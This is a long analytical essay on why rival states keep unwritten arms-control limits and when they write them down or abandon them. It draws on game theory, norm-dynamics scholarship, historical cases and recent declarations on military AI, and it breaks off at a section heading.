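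New START may be the hardest of the three to keep informally because its warhead limit is hard to verify without inspections. Satellite images can show launchers, but not how many warheads each missile carries. Under the treaty, inspectors could check this on a sample of missiles. Under an informal deal, each country could verify the limit of 700 missiles and bombers with reasonable confidence, but would have to rely heavily on intelligence estimates to verify the limit of 1,550 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the two countries cooperate to make their launchers easier to observe from space, which would help more with the limit on missiles and bombers than with the limit on warheads.

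Hope of ratification does little to explain why Reagan kept to SALT II. He never wanted the treaty ratified, and he kept to it partly because he hoped to negotiate a better one. Hope of ratification matters more for the test ban treaty. Governments pay for its monitoring stations, and Russia still runs its own, on the understanding that the treaty may one day take effect. Tonga signed and ratified it in July 2026, but this brought entry into force no closer because Tonga is not one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty first.

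## When does an unwritten norm get written down?

States kept to SALT II and the test ban, though neither became law. Scholars of norms have mostly studied the reverse, where a view about proper conduct spreads among governments and ends up in a treaty. The best-known account, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), divides this process into emergence, cascade and internalisation.

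### The life cycle of a norm

A norm emerges when people with strong views about proper conduct persuade some governments to share them. Finnemore and Sikkink call these people norm entrepreneurs. For example, after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, the Genevan banker Henry Dunant helped found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention, which protected medical staff and the wounded. Norm entrepreneurs usually act from empathy or conviction, and they need an organisation to work through.

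In the cascade, once enough states have adopted the norm, others follow quickly, even without domestic pressure. The leading states praise governments that conform and criticise or punish those that do not. Governments go along because foreign approval makes them look more legitimate to their own citizens, and because leaders want others to think well of them. Internalisation comes when officials stop debating the norm and follow it out of habit. Professional training helps, as when armies teach recruits the laws of war.

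Women's suffrage followed this pattern. In the 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, an early landmark of the American campaign, 20 countries gave women the vote, about a third of those in existence at the time. In the next 20 years, another 48 did, roughly ten times the earlier rate. Some of these were new countries, such as India, which had no old electoral law to overturn.

Finnemore and Sikkink estimate from studies like this one that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted the norm. It also matters which states adopt it. Some are critical, either because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them or because they have unusual moral standing. A state that never made or used land mines was not critical to a ban on them. Sixty states supported the ban by May 1997. France and Britain, which both produced mines, began supporting it that summer,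 and by December 124 states supported the treaty, according to the article. The United States refused to join, but the norm spread anyway.

In this account, norms are usually written down early. Written rules define what counts as a violation and allow states to coordinate their response, as they did with sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War. But women's suffrage spread just as fast where no international body had adopted it, so a norm can spread quickly without a written international rule.

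Finnemore and Sikkink's definition of a norm is also too narrow to cover all the restraint between rivals over ships and missiles. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour, which implies that breaking it is wrong, and they look for evidence of norms in the reasons governments give. For example, when the United States explained why it still needed mines in Korea, it conceded that it had to justify them. Two navies can keep clear of each other purely out of prudence, without either believing that it would be wrong to do otherwise.

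### Has the satellite pledge reached the threshold?

Seven countries had made the pledge on anti-satellite weapons tests by October 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests*. A year later, 37 had made it. Of the 30 newcomers, 26 were European Union members.

The Secure World Foundation later counted 38 states that had made the pledge, or 19.7% of the UN's 193 members. A third would be 65, so another 27 would have to join. The critical states are presumably the four that have destroyed satellites with missiles, and three of them (Russia, China and India) have not made the pledge. By both measures the norm is still emerging, and support for it has hardly grown since 2023.

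Counting votes instead of pledges gives a different answer, since the 155 states that voted for the UN resolution on satellite tests make up 80% of the membership. The 60 states in Finnemore and Sikkink's land mine example were supporters of a ban, so the vote is arguably the fairer comparison. But few states outside the European Union have made the pledge since. A government with no missiles to give up can vote for such a resolution without changing anything it does, and its vote puts little pressure on a government that has them.

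The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons raises a similar doubt. More than a third of the world's states have joined it, but no nuclear-armed state has. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why norms tip, and they suggest a treaty's entry into force as a rough sign of critical mass. That sign depends on the requirements the negotiators chose. The nuclear prohibition needed 50 ratifications, while the test ban has 179 and is still not in force because nine states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

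Other scholars have revised parts of the model. Margarita Petrova argues that the bans on land mines and cluster munitions gained support partly because the major military powers opposed them, which gave campaigners and smaller states a cause to rally around. But those powers' weapons remained outside the bans. *Norm internalisation revisited* (2019) argues that states may never stop contesting a norm, even one that nearly all of them accept. The record on nuclear weapons supports this. Decades after 1945, American officials were still debating whether to use them, and Russian leaders have threatened to since 2022.

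### Why governments leave limits unwritten

The life cycle explains how a norm gains supporters better than it explains why governments that already observe a limit would want it in writing. Governments often don't want this. *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) calls informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. A government that signs a treaty stakes its country's reputation on keeping it, which makes the promise more credible. An informal agreement puts less of that reputation at risk, and governments can reach one quickly and quietly, avoid a fight over ratification, and change or abandon it later.

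The settlement over Cuba had most of these advantages. Two American commitments also show that informal limits are easier to leave. Reagan gave up the SALT II limits by announcing it, while withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 required six months' notice.

Secrecy mattered over Cuba, but Reagan's promise on SALT II and the satellite pledge were both public. Their appeal was probably that neither needed the Senate's consent.

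Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, treat the choice between hard and soft law as a matter of degree. Hard law is precise and binding, and it gives a third party, such as a court, the power to interpret it. An agreement can be softer in any of these respects. Abbott and Snidal argue that softer forms are easier to achieve, intrude less on sovereignty and let states with different interests compromise before they know how a rule will work.

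Most of the agreements between rivals are hard in some respects and soft in others. The 1972 naval agreement is binding, but no court interprets it, and its phrase "well clear" is imprecise. After 1980, SALT II was precise down to a single bomber but bound nobody. The Shenzhen declaration on nuclear war is soft in every respect. Governments can therefore settle a norm's wording separately from its legal force, which they can add later or never.

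In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue that what lawyers call a customary norm is only a pattern that appears when states pursue their interests. States may happen to have the same interest, a strong state may coerce a weak one, or two states may need to coordinate. Two states may also hold back because each fears the other's retaliation, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but Goldsmith and Posner doubt that this kind of restraint can work among many states at once. On their view, a written text can clarify what counts as cooperation, but it adds no sense of obligation.

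The end of SALT II fits Goldsmith and Posner's theory well, since the United States dropped the limits when they began to require it to scrap submarines it wanted. China's 2007 satellite test fits too, because China had no part in the superpowers' exchange of restraint. Eisenhower and Dulles are harder to explain, since they wanted to use atomic weapons freely and found that other people's objections prevented them. Goldsmith and Posner could answer that avoiding those objections was itself an American interest, but if any motive counts as an interest, no evidence could contradict the theory. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms and interests are connected, because people who promote norms plan rationally to change what others want.

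### Comparing the cases

The table sets out eight limits between rivals, with what came before each text and what followed it.

| Limit | Restraint before the text | What prompted the text | Who resisted or stayed out | Conduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | About seven months, after a longer halt had collapsed | Cuban crisis, anger over fallout, tests detectable from a distance | France and China; a quarrel over inspections kept underground tests out | The three original parties tested only underground |
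| Non-interference with spy satellites, 1972 | Nearly a decade | Need to verify missile limits; Moscow summit | Soviet Union, until 1963 | No destructive attacks |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | A lull of little more than a year, which failed | Collisions; Moscow summit | Soviet Union, until 1970; the US refused fixed distances | Fewer incidents |
| SALT II, 1979 | None at the agreed levels | Satellites that could count launchers; Vienna summit | US Senate | A freeze until 1986, without the agreed cuts |
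| Cuba, from 1962 | No agreed text | Crisis, which produced promises only | US declined a formal pledge; Cuba refused inspections | No invasion and no missile base |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Four to six years by three of the five powers | End of the Cold War | Nine of the 44 states that must ratify | No signatory openly tested; three other states did |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons, 2017 | 72 years of non-use | Campaign by states without the weapons | Every nuclear-armed state | Non-use continued, and so did threats |
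| Satellite-test pledge, 2022 | American restraint since 2008 | Russia's test of 2021 | Russia, China and India | No known missile strike on a satellite; weapons in orbit |

Longer restraint did not lead to stronger texts. Non-use of nuclear weapons has the longest record, but the text on it binds none of the states that have them. The naval agreement followed a short lull and has lasted more than half a century. Governments more often wrote a limit down after restraint had failed, as it did with nuclear tests in 1961, at sea in 1970 and with satellites in 2021. Officials have little reason to spend months negotiating a limit that everyone already observes. Spy satellites were an exception, because the two governments wanted a missile treaty that depended on restraint continuing, so they wrote the limit down while it was still working.

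A crisis put most of these limits on the agenda but did not determine what followed. The Cuban crisis helped produce a test ban within a year but no agreed text about Cuba. Five years passed between the Walker's collisions and the naval agreement. Summits set deadlines in 1972 and 1979, though in Shenzhen the leaders met theirs by repeating an old sentence. Changes of leader seem to matter least. The understandings on Cuba passed from Khrushchev to Brezhnev and from Kennedy to Nixon without an agreed text. The nuclear tests of the 1990s are the only case where new leaders plausibly made the difference.

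Three of the eight became binding agreements that took effect among the states they mainly concerned: the partial test ban, the promise about satellites and the naval agreement. In all three,

- both superpowers were doing the thing in question, or had something to lose from it;
- each could check the other without inspectors;
- two or three governments were enough to make the limit work;
- the text left out what they valued most, such as underground tests, the development of anti-satellite weapons or the secrecy of submarines.

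These conditions were not always enough. Washington and Moscow met most of them over Cuba, but Kennedy still preferred not to sign. China now has many satellites to lose and could detect an American test as easily as the Americans could detect a Chinese one, but it has not joined the pledge. The eight cases also cannot establish which conditions are necessary, since the three successes met all of them and occurred within a decade of each other, between the same two powers.

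The broader review by CNAS, which covers limits from ancient bans to modern treaties, supports the points about verification and numbers. It also found that complicated rules can survive in peacetime when only two parties need to agree, and that success with one weapon makes agreement on a similar one easier. The ban on land mines, for example, probably helped bring about the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. However, the review examined whether states held back, not why they wrote the limit down.

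The choice of cases probably makes unwritten norms seem more likely to become rules than they are. Historians notice a habit of restraint when a treaty follows, and then look back for its origins. American and Soviet restraint over neutron bombs never led to a written agreement, and it has been studied much less than the test bans. Fazal and Gunitsky, in *How Norms Die*, note that their colleagues have paid more attention to how norms begin and spread than to how they disappear. The threshold of one third has the same weakness, since it comes mainly from norms that did cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink do mention a failure, the temperance movement, which many campaigners for women's suffrage also organised.

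The table can include a secret understanding only if it later became public. The Cuban case is there because officials eventually talked and archives opened, but others may have held just as long without leaving a public trace. All eight cases also involve the United States, whose records are unusually open. The share of unwritten limits that are eventually written down is therefore unknown, and probably much lower than the table suggests.

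### When writing a norm down weakens it

A state can follow an unwritten limit without saying what it thinks the exceptions are. When governments negotiate a text, each has to defend the exceptions it wants, and the result may permit things that nobody had openly claimed a right to do. The US–Soviet agreement of 1973 began as a proposal to renounce nuclear use but ended up preserving the option of nuclear use in self-defence.

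The law on mercenaries is an example from outside arms control. In *Mercenaries*, Percy (2007) argues that a strong norm produced this weak law, rejecting the common view that states made it weak on purpose because they did not care about the subject. People objected to mercenaries largely because they fight for money, so the drafters of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions made the motive part of the definition. A fighter counts as a mercenary only if he meets all six conditions, including a desire for private gain and pay well above that of ordinary soldiers. A government can avoid the label by enlisting him in its own forces.

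Proposing a written rule can also provoke states to reject it openly. The nuclear prohibition treaty did so in 2017, and the refusals of the three Western nuclear powers now count as evidence against a customary ban on nuclear weapons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter raised the same danger in Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012). Human rights campaigners were pressing the Obama administration to clarify its policy on killing terrorism suspects, and she suggested that they might do better to let it pretend to follow the norm against such killings than to have it openly claim a right to carry them out.

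Carpenter's argument drew on Ryder McKeown's work on American interrogation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Norm regress*, McKeown (2007) argued that members of the Bush administration had broken the rule against torture and had also tried to change what it meant. Carpenter was not convinced that they had weakened the rule internationally, because McKeown relied heavily on the apathy of the American public and she thought the reaction of other governments was the better measure. Still, a treaty already prohibited torture, and its wording did not stop officials from narrowing the definition.

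Whether a rule can be reinterpreted in this way affects whether its challengers narrow it or abolish it. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) compared six cases in which states challenged a norm that had once been strong. Where the challengers were stronger than the defenders, they abolished precise rules in changing circumstances because they could not reinterpret them. Vague rules in stable circumstances survived with a narrower scope. In 2025 five states that border Russia, including Poland and Finland, gave notice that they would leave the land-mine treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines completely and so gave them no exception to invoke.

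Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reply that scholars who announce a norm's death are usually watching states modify or replace it. They argue that norms belong to larger structures of rules and can survive a great deal of non-compliance. One of their examples is the rule against unrestricted submarine warfare, which Panke and Petersohn had counted as dead. Part of the disagreement is about measurement. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) notes that researchers judge a norm's strength by its legal status, by compliance or by how far governments agree on it, and often reach competing conclusions. A treaty always strengthens a norm's legal status, but it may not increase compliance or agreement.

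States also use their own texts to oppose each other's. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes how binding and non-binding rules sometimes work against each other when powerful states disagree about who should bear the burden of a limit. Russia and China's draft treaty on weapons in space and the American pledge on missile tests have partly served this purpose, since each side can point to its own proposal when it declines the other's.

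Writing a norm down seems most likely to help when rivals agree on the limit but keep disputing exactly where it lies, as the two navies did. It is riskier when their agreement depends on leaving some questions unasked. The 1970 understanding over Cuba survived partly because Washington did not insist on Kissinger's list.

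## What makes unwritten restraint collapse?

Vague terms helped the Cuban understanding last, but they cannot protect a limit from a rival that cheats in secret, or from a weapon nobody had in mind when the limit took shape. The Soviet Union secretly prepared nuclear tests before ending the testing moratorium in 1961. The United States openly dropped the SALT II ceilings when keeping to them meant giving up submarines it wanted.

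### How likely must detection be?

In the repeated game described earlier, two states hold back because each fears losing the other's restraint. Each sees a breach immediately. Suppose instead that a state notices its rival's cheating with probability q in each round, and that once it notices, it never holds back again.

T, R and P are again the payoffs from cheating alone, mutual restraint and mutual cheating, and d is the weight on the next round. A state that cheats for one round gains T − R. If its rival notices, the state gets P instead of R in every later round, a loss worth d(R − P)/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when the expected loss is no smaller than the gain:

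q × d(R − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

This rearranges to:

**q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d)/(d(R − P))**

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, a state that cheats gains 2 points and risks losing 18, so q must be at least 2/18, or about 0.11. Each state can miss the other's cheating in eight rounds out of nine and still deter it. The minimum rises as T grows or d falls, as the table shows.

| Payoff from cheating | d = 0.9 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.7 |
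|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| T = 7 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| T = 11 | 0.44 | 1.00 | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that even certain detection would not deter cheating.

A low q, the chance of detecting cheating in any one round, is enough to sustain restraint only if cheating takes many rounds to pay off. If a round is a month and q is 0.11, a state has a 98% chance of discovering a banned warship that takes its rival three years to build, but it would miss a three-month project about 70% of the time. If that project gave the rival a decisive advantage, discovering it afterwards would be little use, because the threat to stop holding back would no longer deter the rival.

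The formula also leaves out false alarms. If honest conduct looks like cheating in one round out of 20, a state that abandons the limit for good at the first sign of cheating will do so after 20 rounds on average, even if nobody has cheated.

### When monitoring reveals too much

A government that cannot monitor a rival well enough on its own could ask it to admit inspectors or hand over data. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why rivals often refuse, even when both want the limit. In their model, one state can secretly invest in weapons, and the other can respond by arming or going to war. The monitoring state needs enough access to deter cheating. But its inspectors also learn other things, such as where a base is weak, which improves its prospects in a war. Above some level of access, it would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the bargain.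 If deterring cheating takes more access than that, no level of access will work, and both states pay for an arms race they would rather avoid.

In the model, a bargain would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, cheating gives a state no military advantage it could not have had without the bargain, and both states save money until one cheats.

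Iraq is a stark example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the international inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam, so inspectors who investigated it would have learned how to reach him. Iraq obstructed those inspections, and senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons.

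The danger of inspections explains why an innocent government might behave like a guilty one, but it cannot fully explain the war of 2003. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, under threat of invasion. The UN withdrew them the following March, before they had finished, because the United States was about to attack.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to making bombers, and only inspectors could have checked them. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would find its stocks of war material dangerously low. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers worried that the French would stop believing the promise if they learned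 of the shortage.

The missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 were small and mobile, so satellites could not reliably count them, but the superpowers found another way to monitor them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not give Soviet inspectors the same access to its own factories. The negotiators settled on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile plant that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides knew that some violations might escape notice, but they did not need perfect monitoring.

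Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The trade-off in their theory might explain that share, but it did not necessarily cause all of it, since governments that did not want a limit could also cite the danger of inspections as an excuse. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* reports that Vaynman's 2026 book argues that domestic uncertainty, created by new leaders or social unrest, can also make agreement possible.

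A tacit norm gives neither side a right to inspect the other, so each must rely on what it can see for itself. A battleship is large and looks unlike anything in civilian use, so Coe and Vaynman expect rivals to have more success limiting warships than cyber weapons of similar power.

### Secrets that rivals keep for each other

Deniability makes a breach harder to punish. A state that suspects cheating but cannot prove it must either ignore it or retaliate and look like the aggressor. The United States would look like the aggressor, for example, if it resumed nuclear testing in response to China's alleged 2020 test.

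But rivals have also used deniability to stop a clash from growing. According to Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, Soviet pilots fought American ones over Korea for two years. Their jets carried Chinese or North Korean markings, and Moscow kept them away from the front line and the sea, where the Americans might have captured a pilot. American officials knew that Soviet pilots were involved and also kept it secret.

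Political scientist Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018), which also covers the Spanish Civil War, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, explains this behaviour. A government that learns of a rival's covert intervention can expose it, but exposure may provoke demands at home for a stronger response. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* describes a second benefit of secrecy, that other states can read the effort to stay hidden as a sign that the intervention will remain limited.

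Deniability can protect a limit or undermine it, depending on whom it deceives. In Korea the American public did not know about the Soviet pilots, but the American government did. It could see that Moscow was holding back from a wider war, and Moscow had reason to fear the consequences if it stopped holding back. In the terms of the game, q was high. According to Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today* (2018), Carson finds that other major powers almost always detect covert interventions. A secret that deceives the rival government undermines the limit, because that government cannot respond to something it has not noticed.

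Kissinger used the same method over Cienfuegos in 1970, when he pretended to be unsure that the Soviet Union was building a base so that the Soviets could leave without embarrassment. However, a government that hides its rival's breach cannot ask other countries to condemn it. Publishing the evidence is not always better, though, because it may persuade other states to cheat too and may show the offender how it was caught. Coe and Vaynman cite work by Carson and Allison Carnegie on this dilemma.

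The four wars Carson studied took place before phone cameras, commercial satellites and security companies that publish what they find about foreign hackers. Two governments can still agree to say nothing, but they now have less control over what others reveal.

### Submarines, bombers and gas in the Second World War

Before the Second World War, governments condemned three methods of fighting as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning, bombing of civilians, and poison gas. Britain and Germany both began the war intending to avoid all three. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, asks why gas was the only one they did not use against each other.

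| Method | Rule before the fighting | What happened between Britain and Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Treaty rule of 1930, reaffirmed in 1936 | Germany had largely dropped the limit by October 1939, and Britain by the spring of 1940 |
| Bombing of civilians | No treaty; an understanding at the start of the war | Both were bombing the other's capital by September 1940 |
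| Poison gas | Geneva Protocol of 1925; pledges renewed at the start of the war | Neither used it |

Governments had written down the rules on both submarines and gas, so a treaty does not explain why the outcomes differed. Observability does not explain it either, since a sunken liner or a bombed city is easy to see. But the victim could not easily tell whether the other government had intended the attack.

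The submarine limit began to fail on the day Britain declared war. A German submarine commander, Fritz-Julius Lemp, torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. Hitler had ordered restraint and at first refused to believe that a German submarine was responsible. Lemp falsely claimed that the ship had been zigzagging without lights. Later that month a German naval staff officer suggested that the navy quietly allow submarines to sink darkened ships in waters that only the British used, as long as captains recorded that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Admirals later testified that the navy never forwarded this suggestion, though one historian says it became policy.

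The limit on bombing survived one apparent breach and then collapsed after another. British aircraft attacked Mönchengladbach in May 1940, perhaps without authority, and Germany did not respond in kind, even after the British cabinet approved further raids. On 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London, killing four people. The damage was slight enough to suggest a mistake, but Churchill, who had been interested in raiding Berlin since July, sent about 100 bombers towards the city the next day.

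The limit on gas survived far worse accidents. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs for use if Germany started a gas war. Legro writes that some 1,000 civilians died, many from the gas. The Allies at first covered up what had happened. At Anzio, a German shell released gas from an Allied depot, and it drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart, who believed him, that it was an accident.

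Legro attributes these reactions to each military's beliefs about how to win a war. German submariners had trained to hunt merchant ships, and the Royal Air Force had built itself around the idea that bombing could break an enemy's morale, so their officers treated accidents as a reason to escalate. Neither the British nor the German army wanted to use gas. British officers disliked the complications it brought, and German generals relied on fast advances that gas would have slowed. Both armies therefore looked for reasons to call each incident a mistake.

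Britain's own submarines fit this account. In December 1939 the *Salmon* met the German liner *Bremen*, which was a legitimate target because it was carrying troops. The submarine's captain followed the treaty rules by surfacing and ordering the ship to stop. A German aircraft then chased the submarine away.

Legro compares his theory with three others across seven outcomes. His fits all seven, while none of the others fits more than three. But he did the scoring himself, and the cases are few.

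Schelling thought fear of retaliation kept both sides from using gas. Legro's evidence shows that fear alone was not enough, because both sides could also expect retaliation for bombing cities and bombed them anyway. A simpler explanation for the bombing is that Britain had few other ways to strike Germany after the fall of France, so it had much more to gain from breaking the limit. Legro answers that Britain had so few other ways because its air force had prepared to bomb cities, and both explanations can be true.

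The ban on gas also had limits. By 1942 the British had little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, which could not retaliate in kind, but they chose to ignore it because they feared a gas war in India. Restraint held between powers that could retaliate and whose armies did not much want the weapon.

### Hacking after the Obama–Xi understanding

Hacking is hard to detect and easy to deny, and both problems affected the best-known attempt to limit it. On 25 September 2015 President Obama and Xi Jinping announced a "common understanding" that neither government would hack to steal intellectual property that would help its companies compete. The two governments also agreed to respond promptly to requests for help with investigations and to review those responses twice a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. The Japan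 Times (2015) reported that Obama threatened sanctions if the hacking continued.

The understanding allowed both countries to keep spying for national security, so whether a theft violated it depended on the hacker's motive. The law on mercenaries has a similar weakness, because its definition of a mercenary includes the fighter's motive.

Nine months later, the security company FireEye published the best early evidence of compliance. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 262 successful intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups the company suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

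The timing weakens the case that the pledge caused the fall. Intrusions were already declining in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, warned that FireEye's report did not prove the deal was working. The pledge may still have helped keep the numbers down, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the other factors.

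FireEye could count only the intrusions it could see, mostly through its own customers and investigations. It also saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the understanding. Some took an interest in navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses. The company admitted that in these cases it could not tell military from commercial espionage without knowing who used the data. A breach of the understanding was therefore hard to establish even when the intrusion was obvious.

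The two governments restated the commitment in October 2017, but it was already weakening. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior US National Security Agency official, said that China was breaking it, although there were fewer attacks than before 2015. The next month the United States charged two men with stealing business secrets for China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation. Some of the earlier fall in attacks may have been a pause while China moved this work from the army to the ministry. The two countries were fighting a trade war by 2018, so China probably had less to lose by annoying Washington. In the formula, this lowers the value of mutual restraint relative to mutual cheating, so deterrence requires a higher probability of detection.

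Neither government appears to have formally renounced the understanding. An official who discovers a theft today can still cite it, but it no longer seems to restrain much.

A United Nations group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, took a broader approach in July 2015, agreeing on eleven voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace. One is that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power supply. The White House cited the group's report in its account of Xi's visit, according to Conventus Law (2015). On 23 December the General Assembly called on states to follow the report. That day, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

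The UN's norms for state conduct in cyberspace have gained support without clearly changing how the strongest states behave. A UN group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, but all UN members endorsed the norms in 2021. In July 2025 they agreed to create a permanent forum on the subject, due to start work in 2026. The norms remain voluntary, and nobody has the authority to rule that a state has broken one.

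In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies to prepare to disrupt them in a future conflict. China denied this. Even if the charge is true, the hackers may not have broken the norm on infrastructure, which covers damage but not preparations for it. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing did not cover preparations either, and the Soviet Union prepared new tests while it was in force.

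### When a new weapon does not fit the old line

Technology can weaken a limit that nobody wants to break. The rules on attacking merchant ships date from a time when warships sailed on the surface and could stop a ship, search it and take its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine had little room for passengers and was vulnerable on the surface, as the *Salmon*'s captain discovered. When governments applied these rules to submarines, they were asking crews to give up most of the submarine's advantage.

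Bombing made it harder to separate military targets from civilians. Soldiers had long been able to distinguish a fortress from the town around it, but pilots flying at night in 1940 could miss their target by 20 miles. Keeping a promise to attack only military targets therefore took accurate navigation as well as good faith. More accurate weapons later made the promise easier to keep, and in the Gulf War of 1991 the American-led coalition made considerable efforts to avoid killing civilians.

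Germany developed nerve agents far deadlier than any gas used in the First World War, but the norm of "no gas" still covered them because it applied to every gas. A limit on a whole category can outlast new inventions within it. The American pledge on satellite tests covers only a particular method, so it doesn't apply to a weapon already in orbit.

Unwritten restraint can also collapse when a new weapon cannot be monitored with the instruments that made the limit possible. Satellites that had counted missiles in silos, for example, could not reliably count mobile missiles. Rivals then need inspectors, which an unwritten norm does not provide.

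Weapons are hardest to limit when the underlying technology also has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the difficulty depends on how easily observers can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely both the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the two uses look alike, a state needs more intrusive checks to catch cheating, and those checks expose more secrets if the technology is widely used. Hacking tools have both problems. An intruder can use the same access to copy a design or to shut down a power station, and the victim may not learn which was intended until it happens.

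## Which limits on AI have governments already declared?

Since 2023, governments have made many public promises about AI, some on military use and others on the safety of the technology in general. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, for example, countries including the United States and China agreed to cooperate on the risks of the most advanced systems. These promises are political commitments, and none gives one state a right to inspect another. The United States and China have also announced understandings with each other. Like their 2015 understanding on hacking, these come out of summits, and each government describes them in its own words.

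### Promises open to every state

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The table compares the documents from those summits with the other main declarations on military AI.

| Instrument | What states declared | Who backed it | Who did not | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | States should use military AI responsibly and lawfully | About 60 states, including the US and China | Russia (not invited), Israel | Almost nothing |
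| US-led Political Declaration, November 2023 | A human chain of command, legal reviews, testing, a way to switch systems off | 58 states by late 2024 | China, Russia, India | Published policies |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Human control over all actions critical to nuclear use | 61 states, including the US | China, Russia | Published policies |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2024 | International law applies to military AI at every stage | 159 states | Russia and North Korea voted against | Almost nothing |
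| General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, late 2025 | Nuclear-armed states should keep humans in control | About 115 states in committee | The US and Russia voted against | Published doctrine |
| REAIM document, A Coruña, February 2026 | Human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command | 35 of the 85 states attending | US, China | Whether governments share information on oversight |
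| General Assembly committee resolution on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | States should negotiate an instrument | 163 states | The US and Russia opposed a similar text in 2025 | Whether negotiations begin |

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Endorsing states promise to have senior officials oversee the applications with the most serious consequences, to train the people who use AI systems, and to test the systems throughout their working lives. The February version also called on states to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version left this out.

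The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the American endorsement, but it has not promoted the declaration either. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed a memorandum in June directing the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum also tells them to keep the systems they use controllable and lines of accountability clear. These aims overlap with the declaration, so the United States may still be following much of it without mentioning it.

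Support for the REAIM documents has fallen among the states that matter most, the opposite of what happens in a norm cascade. The United States and China both backed the general call of 2023, only the United States backed the 2024 blueprint, and neither backed the 2026 document. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead. The documents also became more specific with each summit, so some governments may have left because the promises had gained substance. For the United States, the change of president explains the withdrawal at least as well.

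General Assembly resolutions attract far more votes, but as with the satellite pledge, a vote obliges a government to do very little. The United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but against a later one in 2025. It also opposed the resolution on AI in nuclear command, although in 2022 it had promised, with Britain and France, to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. A government can evidently observe a limit and still oppose other states' efforts to formalize it.

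Outsiders could check little of what these states have promised. They can see whether a government has published a policy, but not what its software does. A drone that a person steers to its target may look exactly like one that picks its own, and a software update could turn the first into the second. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *Position*, point out that nuclear weapons inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can compare with an objective standard. Nothing similar exists for AI. Some researchers try to infer what a model is doing from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept.

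### What did the Geneva talks produce?

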